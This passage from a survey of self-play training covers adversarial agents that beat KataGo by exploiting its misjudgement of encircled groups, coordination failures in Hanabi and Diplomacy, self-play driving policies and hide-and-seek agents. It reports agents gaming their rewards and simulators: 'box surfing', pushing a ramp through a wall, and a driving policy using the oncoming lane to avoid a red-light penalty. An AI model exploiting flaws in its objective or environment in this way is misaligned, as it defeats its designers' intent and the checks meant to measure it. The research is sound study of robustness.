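Search corrects many of a network's mistakes, but it does less for this one. The decisive mistake comes several moves before the ring's capture, and the network rates the positions in between as safe, so the search runs few simulations on the line that leads to the capture. 500,000 simulations were enough for KataGo to find a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600.

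But those positions came from an earlier adversary. After training against deeper search, the adversary set longer traps, with the average distance from the decisive mistake to the capture rising from 6.4 moves to 8.4. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had lost despite a million simulations and gave it a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

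The adversary is very bad at Go, so its wins over KataGo are not evidence of a faster way to train a Go program. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Self-play can get trapped in this kind of rock-paper-scissors cycle, which some researchers had expected to fade at KataGo's level of skill.

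People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough that a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still predicting its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. People have done better with the same strategy. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and others have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also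 lists the commercial program Golaxy.

### Wu's explanation: a counting rule that nearly always works

KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer lets a point on the board exchange information only with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in early 2023, David Wu suggested that it had learned roughly the following rule: each stone takes the count arriving from one side, adds its own liberties and passes the total on. For a count travelling in one direction, a simplified version is

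mₜ(i) = ℓ(i) + mₜ₋₁(i − 1)

where ℓ(i) is the number of liberties at stone i, and mₜ(i) is the count that the stone passes on after t steps, starting from zero. In a line of stones, the count stops growing when it has covered every stone, and it is correct. A ring has no end. Suppose 20 stones form a ring with only 2 liberties between them. After 20 steps the count is 2, which is right. After 60 steps it has gone round three times and stands at 6, so a group that is nearly captured looks comfortable.

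A correct rule would have to track where each count began, which would use more of the network and be harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. The simple rule is right in almost all other games, so training creates very little pressure to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are common and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main cause of the fault.

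One commenter doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because the program fails specifically when a large ring is present. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues got the same result by changing the colour of a single stone, without altering the liberties or the best next moves. They also found a few units deep in the network that responded very differently to whole and broken rings. These results show that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't prove that the network double-counts liberties.

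Self-play can also help preserve an error of this kind. A network usually learns that it has overrated a move by losing games after playing it. But here the same network plays both sides, so the opponent also rates the ring as safe and is unlikely to attack it. The guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't apply, because it assumes that each new version finds the best reply to the earlier ones, and a KataGo that did so would have attacked the rings.

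### Testing a different kind of network

Wu's explanation combines the rarity of large rings with the convolutional network's reliance on neighbours. He said he had no idea whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would do any better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this with a vision transformer. It divides the board into small patches, and each patch can draw on information from every other patch within a single layer.

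The new network, a transformer, learned entirely from its own self-play. With 32,768 simulations per move it played at about the level of the best humans, and a version running twice as many simulations won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against the network at 512 simulations. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games, even when the network ran 65,536 simulations.

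Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11×11 board that Black was winning. The transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. The weakness appeared early in training. The transformer became more vulnerable as it got stronger, and so did a convolutional network they trained for comparison.

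The fault therefore doesn't require a convolutional design, though such a design may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the fault. They also mention that another team's hybrid of the two designs resisted ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives the learner little reason to explore. Their experiment doesn't distinguish this cause from a more general tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts that fail in rare cases.

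### The flying dagger: a repair that held

Early versions of KataGo played badly in Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a very complicated corner opening in which a player must find several unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu collected many variations by hand and started some self-play games from them, and KataGo learned to handle the opening. About 14 per cent of its self-play games now start from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

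Tseng and colleagues did not have this collection, so they trained their transformer without it. The professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger in his first game against the transformer, which misplayed it, and Li kept his lead to the end. The researchers asked him to avoid the opening in the second game, which the transformer won. Two games are little evidence, but a new network trained without the extra positions had shown the old weakness again.

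The flying dagger always starts the same way in a corner, so a large collection of positions can cover most of its important variations. Rings are harder to cover because they can have almost any size, shape and location, and a defender has to recognise all of them.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions with rings. He chose these positions by hand from the adversary's games, and added pairs of positions in which similar groups had different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. Within two months, KataGo's judgement of many such positions had changed greatly, which supports the view that it had misjudged them because it had seen too few.

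By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9 per cent of its games against a KataGo without search, and none when KataGo searched. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary was winning again, still by capturing rings. The same thing happened with each later version that Tseng and colleagues attacked:

| KataGo network | New adversary's method | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of KataGo's |
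|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The "gift" was a new weakness, unrelated to rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly adds a stone, leaving two that the adversary then captures with one stone. KataGo needs to capture that stone, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids because otherwise a game could go on forever. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

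KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule currently forbids. Correct rules in the simulator did not ensure that the network would foresee their consequences in an unusual position. The gift attack is more fragile than the ring attacks, though. Its win rate falls sharply when KataGo runs more than about a thousand simulations, and Pelrine could make it work only against KataGo without search.

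In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries that had beaten the December network. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring, which won most of its games against the May network. Pelrine copied its method and beat the December network on his third attempt, with KataGo running 4,096 simulations.

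### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picking positions requires someone to notice what went wrong. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training. They started from KataGo and the original adversary, and alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.

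With moderate search, each defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against and usually all the earlier ones, so it was not forgetting old defences as it learned new ones. But its defences did not work against new forms of the attack. The last attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the last defender, even when the defender ran 65,536 simulations. Every attacker captured rings of stones, but the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside varied. These differences were so slight that a person who could stop one attack could stop them all.

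Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defender's training had therefore made some attacks harder. In ordinary play, the defender was only about 107 rating points weaker than the original KataGo and still clearly superhuman.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. A defender might still become secure if it faced enough different attacks, but someone has to find them first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that could reduce the computation needed. It searches directly for varied situations in which a system fails, without training an adversary.

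### Training a varied team

Another remedy is to make self-play more varied. AlphaStar's league in StarCraft II did this by adding exploiters, whose job was much like that of KataGo's adversary. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest similar populations for Go, but neither group tested one. Adding more attackers may not be enough if they are too alike. In the nine rounds, all nine attackers descended from the same adversary and kept to the same basic idea.

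In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended AlphaZero so that one network could play chess as a whole team of players, and trained the players to have different styles. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero, including positions of a type that Roger Penrose had devised to confuse chess programs. The players also specialised in different openings, and choosing the best player for each opening gained 50 rating points over AlphaZero.

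This is good evidence that a more varied group finds things a single self-play learner misses. It is weaker evidence that the group would be secure against an opponent that searches for mistakes, because such an opponent adapts, unlike a fixed set of puzzles. A team also has to choose the right member at the right moment, and adding players would not help if they all rated rings as safe.

### KataGo in 2026

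After these tests, the KataGo project continued to release software and networks through 2025, including a network for very large boards. Its latest major release, in 2026, supports transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger than the older design for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues had found the opposite with their own transformer in 2024, so the new transformers are probably much better at ordinary Go than the one they attacked.

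It is unknown whether the current networks are also harder to exploit. The most recent network with a published test of this appears to be the one from May 2024. In 2026 the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, but apparently without using a ring attack, so the match measured KataGo's strength in normal play. Testing the ring weakness would require training a new adversary against the current networks, because in 2023 and 2024 KataGo learned to stop the old attacks but still lost to new ones.

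## Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving: practising with copies, then meeting people

KataGo lost games because an opponent searched for its mistakes. Self-play can also fail between partners who are trying to cooperate, as with the two drivers who had learned to keep to different sides of the road. Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. In the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, agents that excelled among copies of themselves did poorly among people. However, a driving policy that learned entirely from self-play has beaten specialist programs on benchmarks built partly from recorded human traffic, even though driving seems to pose the same kind of problem.

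### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers. Each privately chooses one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so the strangers can't both decide to take, say, the first one.

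An agent that practises with a copy of itself soon settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and then scores 1 every time. Which lever it settles on is random, so two agents trained separately match with probability 1/9, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. They would have received 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever. Ordinary self-play never leads to that choice, because the tenth lever pays less than the others when the partner is a copy.

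Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes the practice partner. Before each practice game, the program randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, separately for each player. Training then looks for the policies that achieve

max over π of the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the joint policy π, φ is a random relabelling, and J is the expected score. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the tenth alone, since moving it would change the payoffs. An agent that always pulls the same 1-point lever now matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine and averages 0.11, while the tenth lever still earns 0.9. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull the tenth lever, and they scored just as well with partners from other runs.

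The tenth lever is the right choice only if the partner reasons the same way, and a human partner hasn't committed to doing so. Hu and colleagues' proof that Other-Play is the best rule applies to two designers who can't talk to each other but both know they face this problem.

### Hanabi: private codes

Hanabi players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, and three misplayed cards end the game.

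Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". Copies of one agent can rely on this code completely, but a partner who hasn't learned it will think the hint is about blue cards.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three runs of each. To measure how much worse the agents did with unfamiliar partners, they compared each agent's score when it played with itself to its score when it played with the other eleven, which they call cross-play.

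| Training method | Average score with itself | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good in self-play, so the training scores did not predict the collapse in the first row. In one failing pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

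Other-Play helps by shuffling the colours separately for each player. One player's "blue" might be the other's "red", so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. In card prediction, an extra training task, the agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard. This encourages it to use what a hint reveals about the cards.

Some private codes survive the shuffling. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code survives because it doesn't depend on which colour is which, and the shuffling covers only the symmetries that the designers have listed.

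Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without knowing how either worked. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games. When the researchers compared games played with the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in 3.

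This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its score with people was much lower, though the sample was small. Good results with separately trained partners therefore do not ensure good results with people, especially if those partners come from nearly the same training process.

Researchers are now asking the same question about language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses Hanabi and a toy version of it with symmetrical payoffs, so the rules don't favour one convention over another, as with the nine equal levers.

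### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy's conventions are much harder to list than Hanabi's interchangeable colours. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player, and attacks usually need support to succeed. Players therefore have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they are not allowed to talk, so they communicate only through their moves.

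In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A turn can offer more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, so a network proposes a manageable set for each player. The program varies the promising ones to find better ones, then computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. It uses the result as the training target for both the proposals and the value estimates.

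They first tested DORA in a popular two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, DORA averaged 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and did well as France, the harder side. Like KataGo, it could still be exploited. An agent trained specifically to beat it won about 86 per cent of games, even when DORA used extra search.

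The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to seven players. To test DORA in the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play against six copies of another. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so seven equally skilled players would average 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

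| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly among DORAs, and DORA was below average among SearchBots. DORA had some success among human-like players, scoring 22.8 per cent against six copies of an older and weaker program. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the poor results, because the two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly when surrounded by copies of the other.

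Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with support orders. Suppose two allies can attack from either of two provinces, with one ally attacking and the other supporting. Either plan works, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. A player that follows one plan among people who always follow the other will keep failing, however well it calculates.

### A penalty for leaving human play

A natural fix is to start from human games and then practise. The last rows of the table show how much this can help, though the agent did best when its designers stopped training early and kept its original, human-like proposals throughout. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in the follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, that agents which merely started from human play drifted away from it as they practised.

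Their solution keeps human play in the calculation permanently. They first train a network to imitate people, and call its policy the anchor, τ. Each player in the simulation then chooses the policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

Here u is the expected value of the policy given what the other players do. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy is

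π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a. Suppose that people choose action A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent, and that A is worth 0.30 and B 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 × e³ = 2.01 for A and 0.9 × e² = 6.65 for B, so the policy plays A 23 per cent of the time and B 77 per cent. Its value after the penalty is 0.216. Copying people exactly would give 0.210, and always playing A would give only 0.070, because the penalty for abandoning B is large. With λ = 0.01, the difference in value matters far more, and the policy plays A more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

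If A and B are worth the same, Q cancels out and the policy copies the human frequencies exactly, for any positive λ. This suits conventions, where the options are equally good and the players only need to agree on one. When one action is clearly better, the agent can still choose it.

AlphaStar had a similar penalty, mainly to help it explore. In Diplomacy the penalty also gives the agent a better model of the people it will play against. The new agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values, so some stay close to human habits and others play more for advantage. For its own moves after the first turn it uses λ = 0.0001, so it is almost free to choose the best reply.

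### Results against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Each agent played 50 of the 200 games. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
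| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to a model that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between DORA and the other three is less likely to be due to luck. BRBot trained only with imitations of people, never with copies of itself, so most of the improvement over DORA may come from practising with human-like partners. In a separate test among computer agents, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent and BRBot 18, which suggests that regularised self-play helps in ways that learning to beat an imitation does not.

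Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Full Diplomacy adds private negotiation between turns, so self-play from scratch won't work. Copies could invent an efficient language of their own, but it would have no reason to be English. Meta's agent Cicero combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Meta AI (2022) explains that Cicero first predicts what everyone will do, then improves its plans, using the same kind of penalty to keep them close to those predictions.

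In 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero scored more than double their average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. Gizmodo adds that it came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament, and that the researchers found no in-game messages suggesting that players thought they were facing an AI. Cicero's success shows that planning can work with human conventions, but these results don't show how much self-play contributed and how much the language model did.

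### Gigaflow: learning to drive without human drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence that self-play alone need not produce a dangerous driver, although Hanabi and Diplomacy would suggest otherwise because drivers also depend on one another's habits. The Apple team built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years, of simulated traffic. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

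Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, and a single network controls them all. They travel to random destinations on eight synthetic road maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 variants. The network receives the nearby road layout and the positions, sizes and velocities of other road users, but not their destinations.

The designers made these copies behave differently in several ways:

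- Vehicle lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres, and vehicles differ in their top speed, acceleration and response to the controls. The smallest stand in for pedestrians and cyclists.
- The reward has nine terms, covering such things as reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, comfort and stopping at red lights. Their weights vary from driver to driver. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic.
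- Up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.
- Traffic lights have random timings, and in a fifth of the training episodes they are all switched off.

The network receives the settings of the vehicle it is driving, but not those of other vehicles. A driver approaching a junction can't tell whether the other car has a high or low penalty for collisions, so it has to watch what that car does and leave room in case the other car makes a bad decision. At test time, the researchers choose cautious settings for the car they are evaluating.

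Without further training, this policy beat the best specialist programs on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. CARLA uses hand-designed routes and hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax reconstruct short scenes from recorded drives. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car in the benchmark swerved into the policy's car, or the scene began with vehicles already overlapping.

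### What the benchmark traffic leaves out

The paper describes these tests as taking place "amidst recorded human drivers". That is true of the scenes, but people did not control the other cars' reactions. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for acceleration:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

A car at speed v accelerates towards its preferred speed v₀ and slows as the gap s to whatever is ahead shrinks towards the safe gap s\*. The constants a and δ set how hard it accelerates. In Waymax, the formula controls the cars' speed along paths that human drivers took. In nuPlan, the cars follow the centre of the lane. The formula doesn't represent drivers who expect to be let in, misread another car's hesitation, or take advantage of a cautious driver.

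A simulated benchmark can instead replay human drivers exactly as recorded. Their behaviour is then fully human, but unlike simulated drivers they can't react, and may drive straight into a car that wasn't in the original scene. In nuPlan, where pedestrians are replayed, four of the policy's 15 collisions were with pedestrians who walked into its car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them.

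The researchers measured Gigaflow's most striking number, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, in their own simulator rather than in either kind of test. The same policy controlled every vehicle, with less randomness and with settings that put safety first. The number is therefore a self-play score, like the 24 points that Hanabi agents earned when playing with themselves. It shows that the policy is very consistent among careful copies of itself, but it can't be compared with human crash rates.

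Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that the work took place entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, since the network receives the positions of objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses perception by training drivers on rendered camera views. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars. It trains each type with its own movement, goals and rewards, still without human recordings.

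### An attempt in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the best account of what policies learn from self-play driving. The team, which hopes to put such a policy on real roads, followed Gigaflow's general approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. Its policies performed much worse than Gigaflow's, scoring about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93.

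They also tested which traffic rules the policy had learned. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another from a side road with a give-way line. The same policy drove both. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the researchers hid the line, the outcome changed in only one scene.

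The copies had learned to settle who goes first without using the rule that people use. The junction is like the lever game in that the reward penalises a collision but is the same whichever car waits. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and the policy's clean record with copies of itself is weak evidence of what would happen then.

Some failures appeared when the other cars followed different rules. On CARLA routes, the policy sometimes moved out to overtake with another car coming the other way. Both cars braked, and then neither cleared the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. They also found that the reward penalised running a red light only on the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes used the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty.

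These results do not refute Gigaflow. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better-studied one trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow also committed very few stop-sign violations in CARLA. It is unclear whether it learned to stop from practice or from a direct penalty, because its paper makes conflicting statements about the reward at stop lines, as Sisask and colleagues note.

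### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, argue that Gigaflow's nine reward terms were a laborious way of getting human-like behaviour. They gave their driver only three rewards: +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They added a penalty, much like the one in Diplomacy, for departing from an anchor policy that imitates recorded human driving. The penalty applies in the situations that self-play produces, including many that the recordings don't contain.

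They tested the drivers among replayed human traffic in 10,000 scenes that they had kept out of training:

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |

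The anchor also made the remaining collisions less severe. In a comparison of the best drivers, the share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The anchored drivers left bigger gaps, gave way more often and took longer to arrive. But with 30 minutes of data, the car left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, up from 0.6 per cent.

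The anchored drivers were compared with bare self-play, which lacked Gigaflow's varied drivers and detailed reward, so the comparison doesn't show that an anchor would improve Gigaflow. The comparison also depends on replayed traffic, and some replayed cars cut in too abruptly for anyone to avoid. This is partly why the anchored drivers' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent in the 200 hardest scenes.

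Researchers disagree about whether the anchor is worth having. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, argues that policies trained only on reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such penalties tie a policy to recorded behaviour and stop self-play from exploring freely. Both can be right. An anchor is a poor guide to an unusual swerve because recordings contain few emergencies, but it can help a policy learn when to give way at junctions, which recordings show often.

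### Arbitrary conventions and varied partners

Driving depends less on arbitrary conventions than Hanabi does. A car needs the same distance to stop whoever is in front of it, and keeping clear of other vehicles is useful among almost any drivers, so a policy can learn both correctly by practising with copies of itself. Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its maps and rewards supplied human conventions, including the best-known arbitrary one, which side of the road to use. The map gave the direction of each lane, and the reward favoured following it. Mirrored maps also gave the policy practice on both sides of the road, which may explain why it coped with nuPlan's scenes from places where traffic keeps left.

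Varied practice partners help most when one response is safe with all of them. If some drivers run red lights, it is sensible to look before entering any junction, although caution can also leave two cars waiting for each other. The nine equal levers have no safe response. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, and the agents still did badly with unfamiliar partners. A population that trains together can agree on a private code just as a pair can. The Tartu drivers had varied rewards, but they all used one network and could have the same habits about who gives way.

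In such cases, an agent needs to practise with partners that use different conventions, or it needs some evidence of which convention people use. Other-Play can provide such partners when designers can list the symmetries. Human data can provide the evidence, and Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest that very little may be enough, perhaps because self-play has already taught the driver to control the car and the recordings mainly have to show how people share the road. The researchers regard performance on real roads as an open question. The Hanabi and Diplomacy agents have played with people who could respond to them, but none of these driving tests included such people.

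## Robots trained in physics simulators

The driving benchmarks were weakest at imitating people. Robot simulators can also get the physics wrong, because programmers simplify contact, friction and motors. Learners find ways to exploit the resulting errors.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could drag the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders' reward was +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Nothing rewarded the use of objects, but self-play led to six strategies in turn:

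1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make shelters.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
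6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Seekers could ride boxes, or "box surf", because of how movement was programmed. An agent moved by applying a force to its own body, even when it wasn't touching the ground, and grabbing a box tied the box to the agent. A seeker on top of a box could therefore grab it and move both itself and the box. A real person on a box can push only against the box, and pushing it backwards cancels the forward push.

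The hiders also exploited a flaw in how the simulator handled contact. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This was probably possible because the physics engine, MuJoCo, lets solid objects overlap slightly when pressed together. In an early version with no outer boundary, the hiders simply picked up a wall and ran backwards with it for ever.

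OpenAI writes that agents quite often exploit an environment in ways its builders did not intend. In hide-and-seek, training could not identify these tricks as mistakes, because they won games under the simulator's rules. The researchers had to watch the games to notice the tricks.

Even the sensible strategies carried over poorly to new tasks in the same simulator. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five tests, and on three of them the agents did slightly better than agents without that training. Although the trained agents had built many shelters before, they learned to build one around a cylinder a little more slowly than an agent starting from scratch and ended up no better at it.

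### The gap between simulation and reality

The "reality gap" is the difference between how well a robot performs in simulation and in the real world. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes that training on the real robot avoids the gap, but real trials take time, wear out the hardware and can break it when the robot tries a bad movement.

*Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) attributes the gap between simulation and reality to mundane causes such as changing friction with the floor, loose joints, small errors in hand assembly, and motors of the same model that behave differently. Because individual robots differ in these ways, even a perfect simulation of the design would be wrong about a particular robot.

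Adding random noise was an early remedy. A policy that depends on an exact sensor reading will fail in a noisy simulation, so training favours policies that tolerate errors. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) recounts an early finding that too much noise was better than too little. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They based their simulator on measurements of the robot and used it to evolve controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light. The controllers carried over to the real robot best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise.

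Too much noise was harmful because controllers could come to rely on it. For example, a simulated robot driving straight at a wall might need a random sensor error to turn left or right, so it could get stuck if its sensors were steadier.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the whole simulator. Each practice episode uses different masses, friction, delays or lighting, and training looks for the policy π that achieves

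max over π of the average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

where ξ is a set of simulator settings and J is the expected reward under those settings.

Suppose a robot holds a 90-gram cube between two fingertips, and the reward favours a light grip. Friction has to support the cube's weight, so each finger must press with a force F that satisfies

2μF ≥ mg

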